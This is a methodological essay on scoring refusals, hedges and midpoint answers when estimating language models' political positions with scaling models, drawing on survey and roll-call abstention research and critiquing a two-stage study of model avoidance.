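Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether a middle option attracts people with moderate views or people who would rather not answer. *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reports a 2008 survey in which interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain or the benefits of genetically modified food. The interviewers then asked anyone who chose "neither agree nor disagree", or its equivalent, whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no opinion at all.

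The vast majority of respondents who chose the middle category had no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues call these responses "face-saving don't knows", and moving them out of the middle category significantly changed the survey's results. The option's wording encourages such responses, because someone who has never thought about nanotechnology can truthfully say that it seems neither important nor unimportant. An ordered scaling model would treat that person as a moderate.

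Midpoints can also have other meanings. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) distinguishes indifference, which can mean a neutral position or no position, from ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative feelings about the same thing. Neither/nor wording suggests indifference, but a language model's both-sides answer looks more like ambivalence, at least in its wording.

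Other evidence supports taking midpoint answers at face value. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Malhotra and colleagues, who asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned. Counting the leaners with the side they named made the measure less valid, and Malhotra and colleagues concluded that people who had chosen the midpoint belonged there. Sturgis and colleagues reply that this is evidence against a hidden lean, but that some people may still have chosen the midpoint because they didn't know.

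Older experiments compared questionnaires with and without a middle option. Schuman and Presser found in 1981 that offering one drew respondents from both sides about equally. The answer-rate ratio was therefore close to 1, so dropping the midpoint answers would give roughly unbiased positions, while giving them half credit would pull those positions toward the middle. Studies by Kalton, Roberts and Holt and by Bishop found only small changes in the balance between the sides, in no consistent direction. Most of these midpoints stood for actual policies, such as keeping marijuana laws as they were, so the result may not apply to neither/nor options.

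The number of options may also matter. Alwin, whose work Sturgis and colleagues also review, found three-point scales significantly less reliable than two-point ones and attributed this to the ambiguity of the middle option. Five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones. This is a mild reason for caution about yes–neutral–no formats like Exler and colleagues'.

These findings show that a single middle category can mix several kinds of response, but they don't show what the mixture is for language models. Sturgis and colleagues chose obscure topics, on which many people have no opinion, whereas the two chatbots in the *Post* replication hedged most on familiar, contested ones. The follow-up question that Sturgis and colleagues used is also less useful for language models, whose stated reasons may be unreliable.

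Comparing questionnaires with and without a middle option carries over better to language models. A person's answer to one version can affect their answer to the other, so survey researchers have to compare different groups. With a language model, a researcher can ask the same model both versions in separate conversations and see which side it picks on the questions where it had chosen the midpoint. If it refuses to answer most of those questions, the comparison will have to rely on the few it does answer.

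### Counting every non-answer for one side

One-side scoring needs the strongest assumption, that every suppressed answer was on the same side. But if an analyst has good evidence that a language model withholds only left answers, counting its non-answers as left gives the true position, as it does for the record with 6 right and 6 left answers.

Scoring a non-answer as one side can also be right when the analyst wants to describe the effects of a system. When a language model sorts petitions, for example, the software may file anything other than "support" under "reject". A refusal then has the same effect on the petitioner as a no, and the analyst should count it as one, just as a "present" vote counts against a bill in the Illinois Senate.

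Scoring non-answers as one side can produce an estimate that mostly measures reticence. In the record with 3 right and 9 left answers, counting the 12 non-answers as right moves the language model from −1.10 to +0.51. A language model that declined all 24 items would be scored as giving 24 right answers, which yields no finite estimate without a prior. A standard normal prior would put it at +2.26, or at −2.26 if its refusals were counted as left, even though it had taken neither side on any item. Any ranking made this way will place the most cautious language models at one end.

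Analysts can score non-answers as one side by accident. In a file coded like Kabir's, where 0 means a conservative answer, a script that filled blanks with zeros would score every refusal as conservative. A classifier that only detects whether a response supports the statement has a similar effect, because it counts refusals the same way as disagreement. If agreeing is the left-wing answer to every statement, all refusals are then scored as right-wing.

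Balancing the wording of the items removes the tilt toward one side, but the estimate is still wrong. Suppose agreement is the left answer on 12 of the 24 items and the right answer on the other 12, and the language model refuses 6 of each. Counting refusals as disagreement then adds 6 answers to each side, which is the same as giving half credit. With 3 right and 9 left answers on the remaining items, the estimate is again −0.51.

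An analyst can also assign a non-answer to a side using the language model's own past answers. The website TrackingAI regularly asks chatbots political questions with four possible answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and no neutral option. When a chatbot refuses, the site may score one of its earlier answers instead, which the site labels as reused and leaves out of its comparison of fresh responses.

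Reusing an old answer, like asking again after a refusal, fills the gap correctly if the chatbot's side is stable, but it can bring back the bias from dropping non-answers if the chatbot picks a side afresh each time. The old answer may also come from a version of the chatbot that its developer has since changed. An analyst can at least use the label to remove the reused answers and see how far the estimated position moves.

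## Giving non-answers a category or stage of their own

An ordered scaling model assumes that a non-answer belongs between left and right. An analyst can instead give non-answers a separate category and estimate from the data which positions tend to produce them. *A Multinomial Framework for Ideal Point Estimation* (Goplerud, 2018) proposes this for surveys, where people skip questions or give unusable replies. Its scaling model is multinomial, so it gives each of several categories a probability without requiring them to be ordered.

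### One position, two steps

The respondent first answers or doesn't, and a respondent who answers then picks a side. Both steps are logistic functions of the same position:

Pr(non-answer) = logistic(a_N × (position − b_N))

Pr(right, given an answer) = logistic(a × (position − b))

Every item now has an extra discrimination, a_N, and an extra difficulty, b_N, for the answering step. If a_N is positive, non-answers become more common towards the right, and if it is negative, towards the left. If it is zero, non-answers carry no information about position, and the result is the same as dropping them. The analyst can estimate which case applies from the data, because people who skip an item usually answer others, and the sides they take there show where on the scale the skipping is concentrated.

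Suppose that Pr(non-answer) and Pr(left, given an answer) both equal logistic(−position). Respondents on the left are then more likely to skip the item, and more likely to pick the left side if they answer it.

| Response | Probability at −1 | Probability at +1 | Which position it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-answer | 0.731 | 0.269 | −1, by 2.7 to 1 |
| Left answer | 0.197 | 0.197 | neither |
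| Right answer | 0.072 | 0.534 | +1, by 7.4 to 1 |

A left answer does not separate the two positions. The respondent at −1 answers 27% of the time and picks the left side in 73% of those answers, while the respondent at +1 answers 73% of the time and picks the left side in 27% of them. Both therefore give a left answer about 20% of the time. A left answer is most probable at 0, where its chance is 25%, so it is weak evidence of moderation.

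An analyst who dropped the non-answers would read the same left answer as favouring −1 by 2.7 to 1. That reading is also valid, since it correctly describes respondents who answer, but it ignores the fact that respondents further right are more likely to answer. Using this fact makes the estimate more precise. For a respondent at 0, 24 such items give a standard error of 0.33, compared with 0.58 if the analyst drops the non-answers. A respondent who answered all 24 items under the ordinary scaling model would have a standard error of 0.41, so a record with informative gaps can give a more precise estimate than a complete one.

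The answering step can even use non-answers that depend on the withheld answer, as long as all respondents withhold answers in the same way. If every respondent withholds 60% of its right answers and none of its left ones, on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a non-answer is 2.7 times as likely at +1 as at −1, the same ratio as for a right answer. The fitted scaling model would therefore treat non-answers on this item as evidence of a position on the right, without any information about why respondents gave them.

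### What a shared position assumes

Because the method uses a single position to explain both whether respondents answer and what they answer, it assumes that two respondents with the same politics are equally willing to answer. This may be close enough to true of people for the method to be useful, but it probably isn't for language models, since developers differ in how much political restraint they train for.

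The 24-item example shows the drawback. Each record below has one right-leaning answer for every three left-leaning ones, and the records differ only in the number of non-answers. The last two columns fix b_N at 0 in the answering step and a_N at either −1 (non-answers more common on the left) or +1 (more common on the right).

| Right | Left | Non-answers | Dropped | Non-answers more common on the left | Non-answers more common on the right |
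| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | −1.10 | +0.51 | −1.95 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | −1.10 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | −1.10 | −1.53 | +1.10 |

In the top row, a language model takes the left side on 18 of 24 items but is placed right of centre, because it answers so readily and the scaling model associates readiness with the right. Such a record would be very rare if reticence were related to position in this way. If reticence instead reflects a developer's training, the estimate is misleading in the same way as an ordered model's. The usual remedy is to give each respondent its own answering propensity, which may be correlated with position.

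A logistic curve also either rises or falls throughout, so the answering step cannot describe non-answers that are most common in the middle. The nearly indifferent legislator abstained on 76% of bills when her position matched their difficulty and on about 12% when she stood one unit away on either side. If legislators are spread evenly around the difficulty, the best-fitting a_N is zero. The scaling model then treats the abstentions as ignorable, which produces the same error as dropping them.

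The order of the steps determines whether a non-answer can be a sign of moderation, so the analyst could change the order to allow for this. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, shows that the standard scaling models for several ordered categories are all built from two-way comparisons, and differ in which categories they compare. Suppose the first step separates left answers from everything else, with Pr(left) = logistic(−position − 1), and the second separates right answers from non-answers, with Pr(right, given not left) = logistic(position − 1). Non-answers are then most common at position 0, where they make up 53% of responses, and fall to 26% at −2 and +2.

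Tutz also stresses that the parameters of a later step apply only to respondents who reach it. With answering as the first step, b is the position at which the *given* answers split evenly. It does not directly measure how the people who skipped the item would have split. If everyone withholds half of their right-leaning answers, the imbalance shifts b, just as it does when the analyst drops the non-answers.

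### Non-answers in an American election survey

Goplerud applied the method to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters. He treated non-response as a category with its own probability instead of deleting it. Some questions drew far more invalid answers than others, particularly those that asked respondents to evaluate a specific social group. On many of these questions, the results suggested that non-response was hiding non-centrist views, typically conservative ones.

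For these questions, both usual shortcuts would distort the results. Coding a skipped question at the midpoint would make the people who skipped it look moderate on it, and dropping their responses would leave the remaining answers less conservative than the public's views.

But the evidence that these people hold conservative views on the skipped question is indirect. The scaling model places them on the right based on their other survey answers, then predicts a conservative answer here too. A conservative who had no opinion of the group in question, or who objected to being asked, would look the same in the data as one who was hiding a conservative view. Goplerud calls the results exploratory.

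The finding is also a warning about using midpoint codes for language models, but the numbers don't carry over. A person may skip a question about a social group because the honest answer would sound hostile, whereas a language model may refuse because its developer trained it to avoid the topic. An analyst who calibrates a and b on people should therefore not also take a_N and b_N from people. If people on the right skip the items more often, and the analyst holds that pattern fixed, a language model with three left answers, one right answer and 20 refusals moves from −1.10 to +1.10 (bottom row of the table). Nearly all of that movement comes from the assumption that language models refuse for the same reasons as people.

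### A two-stage study of language models

Wachter and colleagues treated avoidance as a separate stage in a study designed for language models. They drew on Jim Everett's 2013 conservatism scale to write 105 statements on American economic and social issues, including taxes, abortion, guns, immigration and religion. Eight experts and peers reviewed the drafts.

The study used six language models. Two were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model from Meta, both as released by their developers. The other four were liberal and conservative versions of these two, which the researchers trained on at most a few dozen example answers. The liberal Llama needed only 16 examples and the conservative one 33.

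Every model responded to every statement 105 times in free text, which makes 66,150 responses. Another language model, Mistral Small, then gave each response one of five labels: strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree, or "prefer not to answer". The avoidance rates differ enormously:

| Language model | Responses labelled "prefer not to answer" | Statements answered per run of 105 |
| --- | --- | --- |
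| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.55% | 8 |
| Left-GPT | 0.42% | 105 |
| Right-GPT | 1.66% | 103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 47 |
| Left-Llama | 3.54% | 101 |
| Right-Llama | 12.56% | 92 |

In the avoidance stage, Wachter and colleagues fitted the ordinary two-parameter logistic equation to whether a response avoided the statement. In the answer stage, they fitted a generalized partial credit model to the responses that took a side. This is a scaling model for ordered categories. For each pair of neighbouring categories, it gives the chance of the higher one, given that the response falls in one of the two:

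Pr(higher category, given one of the two) = logistic(a × (position − threshold))

Four categories have three such thresholds. These allow the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ from the gap between "agree" and "disagree", and both gaps to vary from one statement to the next.

The study concludes that some off-the-shelf language models, especially ChatGPT, are far less ideologically biased than earlier work claimed, because they mostly avoid taking a side.

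### Checking the formulas and the coding

The preprint's formulas don't match these standard forms. In both stages, the denominator is 1 − exp(a × (position − b)), or the same expression with a threshold, but the logistic function has a plus sign there. With the minus sign, the "probability" is 1.54 when the exponent is −0.5 and infinite when the exponent is 0.

The formula for the answer stage also conditions on the response being in *at least* the lower category, rather than in one of two neighbouring categories. In Tutz's taxonomy, that condition belongs to the sequential model, where a respondent moves up through the categories one step at a time. With a = 1 and all three thresholds at 0, a respondent at +1 has a 64% chance of reaching the top category under the partial credit model and a 39% chance under the sequential model.

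These are probably mistakes in the write-up, because Wachter and colleagues fitted both stages with established R packages and the minus sign could not have produced usable probabilities.

A more important problem is that they take a positive item difficulty to mean that agreeing with the statement is right-wing, and a negative one to mean that it is left-wing. An item's difficulty gives its location on the scale, while its direction comes from how the analyst codes it and from the sign of its discrimination. A conservative statement that even moderate respondents accept, for example, would have a negative difficulty.

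The coding list also surprisingly codes as left-leaning the statements that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare and that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful. It omits the statement that the government should ensure similar economic opportunities for everyone, which most American readers would place on the left. If the software could estimate a negative discrimination for a reversed item, the estimated positions may have been little affected, but the published difficulties of those items would be hard to interpret.

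### Does avoidance show that a model is unbiased?

The conclusion about bias is partly a claim about what users read. If the labels are right, this version of ChatGPT took a side in only 7.45% of its responses to these 105 statements, so its shares of left and right answers could differ by at most 7.45 percentage points. But text that avoids agreeing or disagreeing can still lean to one side, as GPT-5.5's both-sides answers did.

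The other claim is about which side a language model takes when it has to choose, and avoiding the question is not evidence either way. Many of the earlier studies forced a choice. Wachter and colleagues themselves cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that language models answer differently when a questionnaire makes them use a fixed scale. Low bias in free text and a clear lean under a forced choice could therefore both be correct findings.

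The preprint's abstract says that off-the-shelf models often avoid engagement "rather than exhibit bias". The abstract of the July 2025 workshop version (Wachter and colleagues) is more careful. It drops that contrast and says that frequent avoidance calls earlier claims of partisan bias into question. The avoidance rates support this weaker statement, at least for claims about free text.

The answer stage estimates positions from the responses that take a side, but it does not correct for which responses those are. Wachter and colleagues describe bias and avoidance as related behaviours, yet they fit a separate latent score in each stage, and no equation connects the two. A language model's avoidance therefore has no influence on its estimated position, and the answer stage gives the same result as dropping the non-answers.

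Dropping non-answers is especially risky when a language model rarely answers, because a small gap between its answer rates for left-leaning and right-leaning answers then produces a ratio far from 1. On items with a = 1, if a model gives 90% of its would-be right-leaning answers and 95% of its left-leaning ones, the shift is only −0.05. If it gives 5% and 10%, the gap is still five percentage points, but the shift is −0.69. ChatGPT's answer rate was 7.45%, so even a slight political asymmetry in what it was willing to answer could have moved its estimated position a long way.

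With about eight answers per run, the position is also imprecise. Two right-leaning and six left-leaning answers to items with a = 1 and b = 0 give an estimate of −1.10, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.5. Repeating the run 105 times narrows the interval only for the statements ChatGPT answered. If these were always the same eight or so, and nearly everyone agrees with them (for example, that the state should ensure healthcare for children), the repetitions would add little information about its position on contested issues.

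A shared position in the style of Goplerud would not have solved the problem. If ChatGPT stands between its left and right versions, the answering step would require its avoidance rate to lie between their rates of 0.42% and 1.66%, but its actual rate was 92.55%. An ordered middle category would fit this pattern much better, but ChatGPT's avoidance would then count as centrism, when fine-tuning is the likelier explanation. The tuned versions were trained on one-sided example answers, so they learned to answer as well as what to answer. The avoidance stage therefore mostly separates tuned models from untuned ones.

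### Six language models are not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues ran each language model 105 times to follow a rule of thumb that a scaling model needs at least five respondents per item. The six models gave 630 runs in total, more than the 525 the rule requires. But the rule assumes separate respondents, and 105 runs of ChatGPT are repeated measurements of one respondent.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent respondents that clustered data are worth. With 630 runs in clusters of 105, it is

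630 / (1 + 104 × r)

where r is the share of the variation that lies between language models and not between runs of the same one. With r = 0.5 the runs are worth 12 respondents, and with r = 0.9 they are worth 7. When avoidance rates range from 0.42% to 92.55%, r is likely to be high. The fit statistics in the study, R² values of 0.864 and 0.896, don't answer this concern, because a scaling model can reproduce the differences among six language models very well without its item parameters holding for a seventh.

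Judging by the avoidance rates, the tuned versions also supplied about 88% of the answers in the answer stage, while ChatGPT supplied less than 2%. Positions on the scale are therefore mainly relative to four models that the researchers trained to be partisan. The untuned Llama fell between its two tuned versions, and Wachter and colleagues describe its output as balanced overall. But any model less extreme than those two versions would fall between them, including one well to the left of the public. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias only relative to these baselines.

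### Where the hedges went

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left a middle category for both-sides answers out of their five labels, citing research by Robert Johns that middle options make survey items less valid on polarising topics. That is a reasonable concern for a questionnaire, where a middle option can attract people who would otherwise take a side. But the language models wrote free text without seeing the labels, so a middle label would have recorded both-sides answers without encouraging them.

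Without such a label, Mistral had to code a balanced essay as "prefer not to answer" or as supporting whichever side the essay seemed to favour. The study does not report how often each happened. The preprint's appendix describes a well-aligned language model as one that presents a plurality of views, but under this coding such a model might have the same avoidance rate as one that refused to discuss politics.

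Labelling errors are another concern when nearly all responses fall in one category. Suppose Mistral labelled 5% of ChatGPT's avoidances as answers and made no other errors. ChatGPT's true avoidance rate would then be 97.4%, and about two thirds of its apparent answers would be avoidances, so the answer stage would estimate its position mostly from mislabelled responses. Wachter and colleagues criticise other studies for using AI judges without validation, but the preprint reports no comparison of Mistral's labels with human ones.

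*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in Sweden's 2026 election, uses a finer scheme. Its classifier has five stance labels, ranging from text that presents only the "pro" side to text that presents only the "con" side, and a sixth label for refusals. A response that overwhelmingly favours one side but mentions an objection gets its own label, which preserves the leaning hedges that Wachter's scheme would lose. The neutral label still combines roughly balanced text with text that is descriptive or unclear. The researchers had prepared 540 responses for two people to code independently, but had not finished that check.

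### Newer models and newer designs

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B are old, so their avoidance rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Framing the Narrative* gave each language model a short biography of a user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of prompts at the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. These figures count only refusals, so they are not directly comparable with Wachter's broader category, but they show that some recent models still refuse often enough to make an answering step worth modelling.

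In the same study, the two Llama models refused most often on abortion, Ukraine, Gaza and Indigenous rights, and seldom on gun control, climate or healthcare. This suggests that each item needs its own b_N, as in Goplerud's model, because a single refusal rate per language model would miss most of the pattern.

Refusal rates vary by language, which makes it harder to tie the answering step to political position. On Swiss referendum questions, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that Gemini refused most in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a larger gap from Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In a scaling model with one shared position, such a gap would have to count as a political difference between the Russian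 and English versions of the chatbot. That difference may exist, since answers can also change with language, but a refusal rule applied in only one language would produce the same gap.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* treats engagement (whether the system takes a position) and stance (which position it takes) as separate outcomes for each topic and each kind of user, without using a latent scale. Like Wachter's coding, it counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal. It adds a control that Wachter's study lacked, a question about pineapple on pizza, and every system accommodated the user on it. The systems could therefore take a side, and their restraint on politics was specific to the topic.

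Separating the two outcomes also revealed a change between two versions of Grok. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones. The paper reports that the average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. An ideal point estimated by pooling conversations with all users could fail to show it for the same reason.

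Researchers who also want a latent scale can extend the two steps into a tree. *fIRTree* (2021) describes such trees for rating scales, where the respondent decides whether to respond, then chooses a direction, then decides how strongly to express it. For language models, the steps could be whether to refuse, whether to hedge and which side to take, which would give refusals and both-sides answers separate codes. A tree can use one latent trait throughout or a separate trait for each step. With separate traits, it estimates the traits and their correlations together, which Wachter's two separate fits could not do.

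With a discrimination and a difficulty at each of the three steps, 105 items have 630 parameters, far too many to estimate from six language models. *fIRTree* allows common item effects at each step, which would greatly reduce the number. But using them would mean assuming that every topic provokes refusals equally, which the Llama results contradict.

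## Modelling the decision to answer together with the position

A tree with separate traits for answering and for politics is one kind of joint scaling model. Such models use one table to estimate both whether respondents take sides and which sides they take, with an equation for each. The link between the equations determines what a non-answer can reveal about a respondent's position. If the equations are not linked, as in the two separate fits of Wachter and colleagues, the estimated position is the same as if the analyst had dropped the non-answers.

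### Three ways to link the equations

The simplest link puts the position itself into the answering equation:

Pr(answer) = logistic(k × position − d)

Here d is high for items that respondents tend to avoid, and k is positive if respondents further to the right are more willing to answer. This reverses Goplerud's answering step and has the same weakness, since it requires two respondents with the same politics to be equally willing to answer.

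A propensity model removes that restriction by giving each respondent a second trait, its general tendency to take sides:

Pr(answer) = logistic(propensity − d)

Positions and propensities to answer follow a joint normal distribution across respondents, and the analyst estimates the correlation between them together with the other parameters. Holman and Glas (2005) developed a general method of this kind and demonstrated it on data for calibrating a medical disability scale. O'Muircheartaigh and Moustaki (1999) developed one for attitude surveys. These methods can place a language model that often declines to answer on the left, on the right or in the centre.

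The remaining option links the random disturbances. It comes from the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s on selection, for example on wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. The respondent

- favours the right side if a × (position − b) + e₁ is above zero
- answers if propensity − d + e₂ is above zero

The disturbance e₁ is whatever pushes the respondent towards the political right on this occasion, and e₂ is whatever makes it more likely to answer. Both are usually assumed to be normal, with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the respondent is more likely to answer when it leans right, so its right-leaning answers go missing less often than its left-leaning ones.

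| Link between the equations | Non-answers it can correct for |
| --- | --- |
| Shared position | position-dependent, if respondents with the same politics are equally reticent |
| Correlated propensity | position-dependent, even if they differ in reticence |
| Correlated disturbances | answer-dependent, if the data can determine ρ |

### What a correlated propensity changes

In a propensity model, a respondent's non-answers affect its estimated position only through the prior. Suppose position and response propensity each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among respondents with a given propensity, positions then have mean correlation × propensity and variance 1 − correlation². In effect, the analyst drops the non-answers and gives respondents that answer less often a different prior from those that answer more often.

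Take a language model whose propensity is known to be one standard deviation below average, and items with a = 1 and b = 0. It withholds left and right answers at the same rate, and its true position is −1.10:

| Correlation of position and propensity | 3 right, 9 left | 30 right, 90 left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 (reticent models tend to be on the left) | −0.88 | −1.07 |
| 0 | −0.78 | −1.05 |
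| −0.5 (reticent models tend to be on the right) | −0.55 | −1.01 |

The correlation between position and propensity to answer noticeably affects a respondent's estimated position when there are few answers, but it hardly matters with ten times as many, because the answers then outweigh the prior. The propensity model also improves the estimates of the item parameters. If right-wing respondents tend to skip an item, the model accounts for their missing answers when it estimates the item's difficulty, so the item's right-wing answer no longer looks unusually extreme.

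Letting the propensity to answer correlate with position does not correct for non-answering that depends on the answer. Given position and propensity, the equations assume that a respondent is as likely to answer when its answer would be right as when it would be left, which fixes the answer-rate ratio at 1. In the record with 6 right and 6 left answers, the language model's true position was −1.10 and it had withheld 12 left answers. With a correlation of +0.5, the propensity model places it at −0.15. With ten times as many items in the same proportions, the estimate is −0.02, which is further from the truth.

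This is easy to overlook because authors often describe propensity models as models for "non-ignorable" missing data. The description is accurate, since the non-answers carry information about position, but it covers only some of the possible problems.

### What correlated disturbances need

A selection model can represent answer-dependent non-answering, but the answers to one item do not determine how strong it is. Suppose a language model answers an item in half of its runs, and two thirds of the answers it gives are right-leaning. With normal disturbances, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, several combinations of ρ and position fit these figures exactly. They differ in what would happen if some change in the prompt made the language model answer 84% of the time without affecting which side it favours:

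| Correlation ρ | Position | Right share at 50% answering | Right share at 84% answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 0.00 | 67% | 56% |
| 0 | +0.43 | 67% | 67% |
| −0.5 | +0.79 | 67% | 75% |

With only the 50% condition, the analyst cannot tell a centrist model that withholds left-leaning answers from a right-leaning model that withholds right-leaning ones. The 84% condition distinguishes the two. If the answers given only in that condition are mostly left-leaning, the model had been withholding left-leaning answers.

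This comparison assumes that some variable affects whether the outcome is observed but has no direct effect on the outcome, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Klingler, Hollibaugh and Ramey (2015), in *Don't Know What You Got*, note that selection models need such restrictions for identification. They add that these models treat every missing answer as the result of a single choice, although people may fail to answer for several reasons.

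Without such a variable, a selection model with many items and respondents may still return an estimate of ρ, but the estimate then comes from the assumed shape of the disturbances. If the disturbances are not jointly normal, the estimate may reflect that incorrect assumption and have nothing to do with withheld answers.

### Joint models of legislative votes

Rosas and Shomer's model of the Argentine lower house combines a propensity with an unusual link. In the form that Luque and Sosa give, a member

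- favours yea if m + a × position + g × propensity to abstain + noise is above zero
- abstains if h + k × propensity to abstain + noise is above zero

The model estimates m, a, g, h and k for each bill. The propensity to abstain appears in both equations, while the position appears only in the equation for the vote. Suppose a bill has g = 0.5 and two members share a position that would normally make them equally likely to favour yea or nay. If one has a propensity of +1 and the other −1, the first favours yea 69% of the time and the second 31%. The model can therefore attribute to the propensity to abstain some of the voting that a standard model would attribute to ideology. But the noise terms in the two equations are independent, so the model still cannot correct for a member who skips a bill because of how she would have voted on it.

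The Argentine record had no vote in 32% of its cells, leaving the average member with votes on about 44 of the 64 roll calls. To compensate, Rosas and Shomer drew on earlier research suggesting that a party's delegation from each province tends to act together. They gave members of the same delegation a common prior for their propensity to abstain. According to Luque and Sosa, the model performed adequately compared with one that ignores abstentions, and it showed which bills drew the most abstentions. However, the chamber had 20 parties, and the results were informative only about the majority and the opposition.

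An analyst could give models from one developer a common prior for reticence. This would help when a model has answered few items, but it would also hide a change of policy between two generations of that developer's models.

In *No News Is News*, Rosas and colleagues set their competing-principals model within a general framework for modelling non-response and vote choice together. Luque and Sosa describe the approach as keeping the vote binary while modelling the joint probability of how a member votes and whether the chamber records her vote. Rosas and colleagues apply it to simulated and real votes and conclude that modelling presumed patterns of non-response can greatly affect the inferences.

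An earlier example shows why a theory about principals can do what a correlation alone cannot. A member of a left-wing party would vote left on 70 bills and right on 30, but she skips 20 of the 30 votes on which she would have defected. The bills have a discrimination of 4 and a difficulty of 0:

| Assumption about the 20 missing votes | Right | Left | Estimated position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
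| They would have split like the rest | 10 | 70 | −0.49 |
| She was avoiding a break with her party | 30 | 70 | −0.21 |
| She was avoiding a break with her voters | 10 | 90 | −0.55 |

These are extreme cases, since a fitted model would usually assign each missing vote a probability instead of a side. The assumption about her party recovers her true position of −0.21, while the one about her voters makes the estimate slightly worse than dropping the votes would. The analyst knows how her party voted on each bill, and therefore which vote would have been a defection, but not whether she feared her party or her voters.

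Rosas and colleagues advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds whether to model non-response, because measures of fit cannot settle the question. For language models, the theory would have to describe how developers behave. An analyst who knew that a developer had penalised right-wing statements on immigration could build this into the answering equation for those items. But most published policies call for neutrality between the sides, so an analyst cannot tell from them in which direction to correct the estimates.

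*Measuring and accounting for strategic abstentions in the US Senate, 1989-2012* (Moser and Rodríguez, 2015) uses what Luque and Sosa describe as an ordinal model with non-response between nay and yea. The study covers 12 Congresses and identifies senators who consistently abstain for ideological reasons, as well as bills on which ideology is a key driver of abstention. Identifying the equivalent questions would be particularly useful for language models, because their refusals may depend on ideology when the subject is abortion but not when it is tax.

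In the ordinal Senate model, an abstention is a sign that the senator was close to indifferent. In the competing-principals model, she may have had a clear preference but abstained because one of her principals would have punished her for voting on it.

### Separating ignorance from reluctance

Klingler and colleagues split non-answers by cause. They adapted a model that Bradlow and Zaslavsky had built in 1999 for customer-satisfaction surveys, and applied it to an American survey from 2014 that asked people to place nine political figures and institutions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A person can fail to answer at two points. The figure may mean too little to her for her to form an opinion (low saliency), or she may have a moderate opinion and hesitate to give it (low decisiveness). The chance of a non-answer is

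Pr(non-answer) = r + (1 − r) × s × (1 − t)

where r is the chance that the figure is not salient, s is the chance that an opinion is moderate, and t is the chance that someone with a moderate opinion reports it. People with extreme opinions always answer once the figure is salient to them.

That last assumption lets the model tell the two causes apart. Take 100 opinions, half of them moderate:

| | Extreme answers | Moderate answers | Non-answers |
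| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone answers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lack of information (r = 0.4, t = 1) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Reluctance (r = 0, t = 0.2) | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Lack of information thins out all answers equally, while reluctance removes only those near the middle.

Klingler and colleagues applied the model to neuroticism, a personality trait they treat as sensitivity to punishment for mistakes. Among 817 respondents, the predicted share of non-answers rose from 32% for people two standard deviations below average to 44% for people two above. In the model, low saliency explains the rise. The estimated effect of neuroticism on saliency was negative with a probability of about 93%, but its effect on decisiveness was as likely to be positive as negative. Klingler and colleagues suggest that neurotic people may have had little reason to hesitate because an internet survey may carry no penalty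 for a wrong answer.

For language models, the separation is attractive but rests on a doubtful assumption. A model trained to be neutral may hedge even when its forced choices are lopsided. Suppose only 5% of its opinions are moderate and it takes no side on 90% of items. Even if it never reported a moderate opinion, r would have to be at least 0.89 under the formula. The analyst would conclude that the model lacked information on nearly nine items in ten, when its developer had trained it to hold back.

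A version for language models should therefore allow for reluctance at any position. It would then need another way to detect lack of information, such as a measure of how well the language model answers factual questions about each item.

### A correlated-probit correction for surveys

A recent method from survey research shows how far correlated disturbances can get with a measure of reluctance. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, extend a method that Michael Peress published in 2010 for yes–no questions. They model two ordered outcomes at once:

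- opinion = the effect of the person's characteristics + ε
- reluctance = the effect of the person's characteristics + η

Thresholds divide opinion into the answer categories and reluctance into degrees of cooperation. People who never took part form the last category of reluctance, after the least cooperative respondents. The correlation between ε and η, again called ρ, measures how strongly opinion and reluctance are related among otherwise similar people. If reluctant respondents are gloomier than willing ones, the estimated opinions of people who never took part are gloomier still.

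The paper uses about 3,000 observations from the 2024 American National Election Study and measures reluctance with a seven-level rating of the interview. For satisfaction with life, ρ was about 0.49. People who were dissatisfied with their lives liked the interview less, and the correction raised the estimated share of dissatisfied people considerably. For the question of whether the national economy had improved, ρ was almost exactly zero and the correction changed nothing. Because one survey can need a correction on some questions and not on others, there is reason to let ρ vary between items in a scaling model.

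The result for life satisfaction depends on what the interview rating measures. Someone in a bad mood might give low marks to both her life and the interview without being less willing to take part in surveys. Lafférs and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the assumed structure. They recommend adding a predictor of participation that plausibly has no effect on the opinion, such as the number of times an interviewer had to call.

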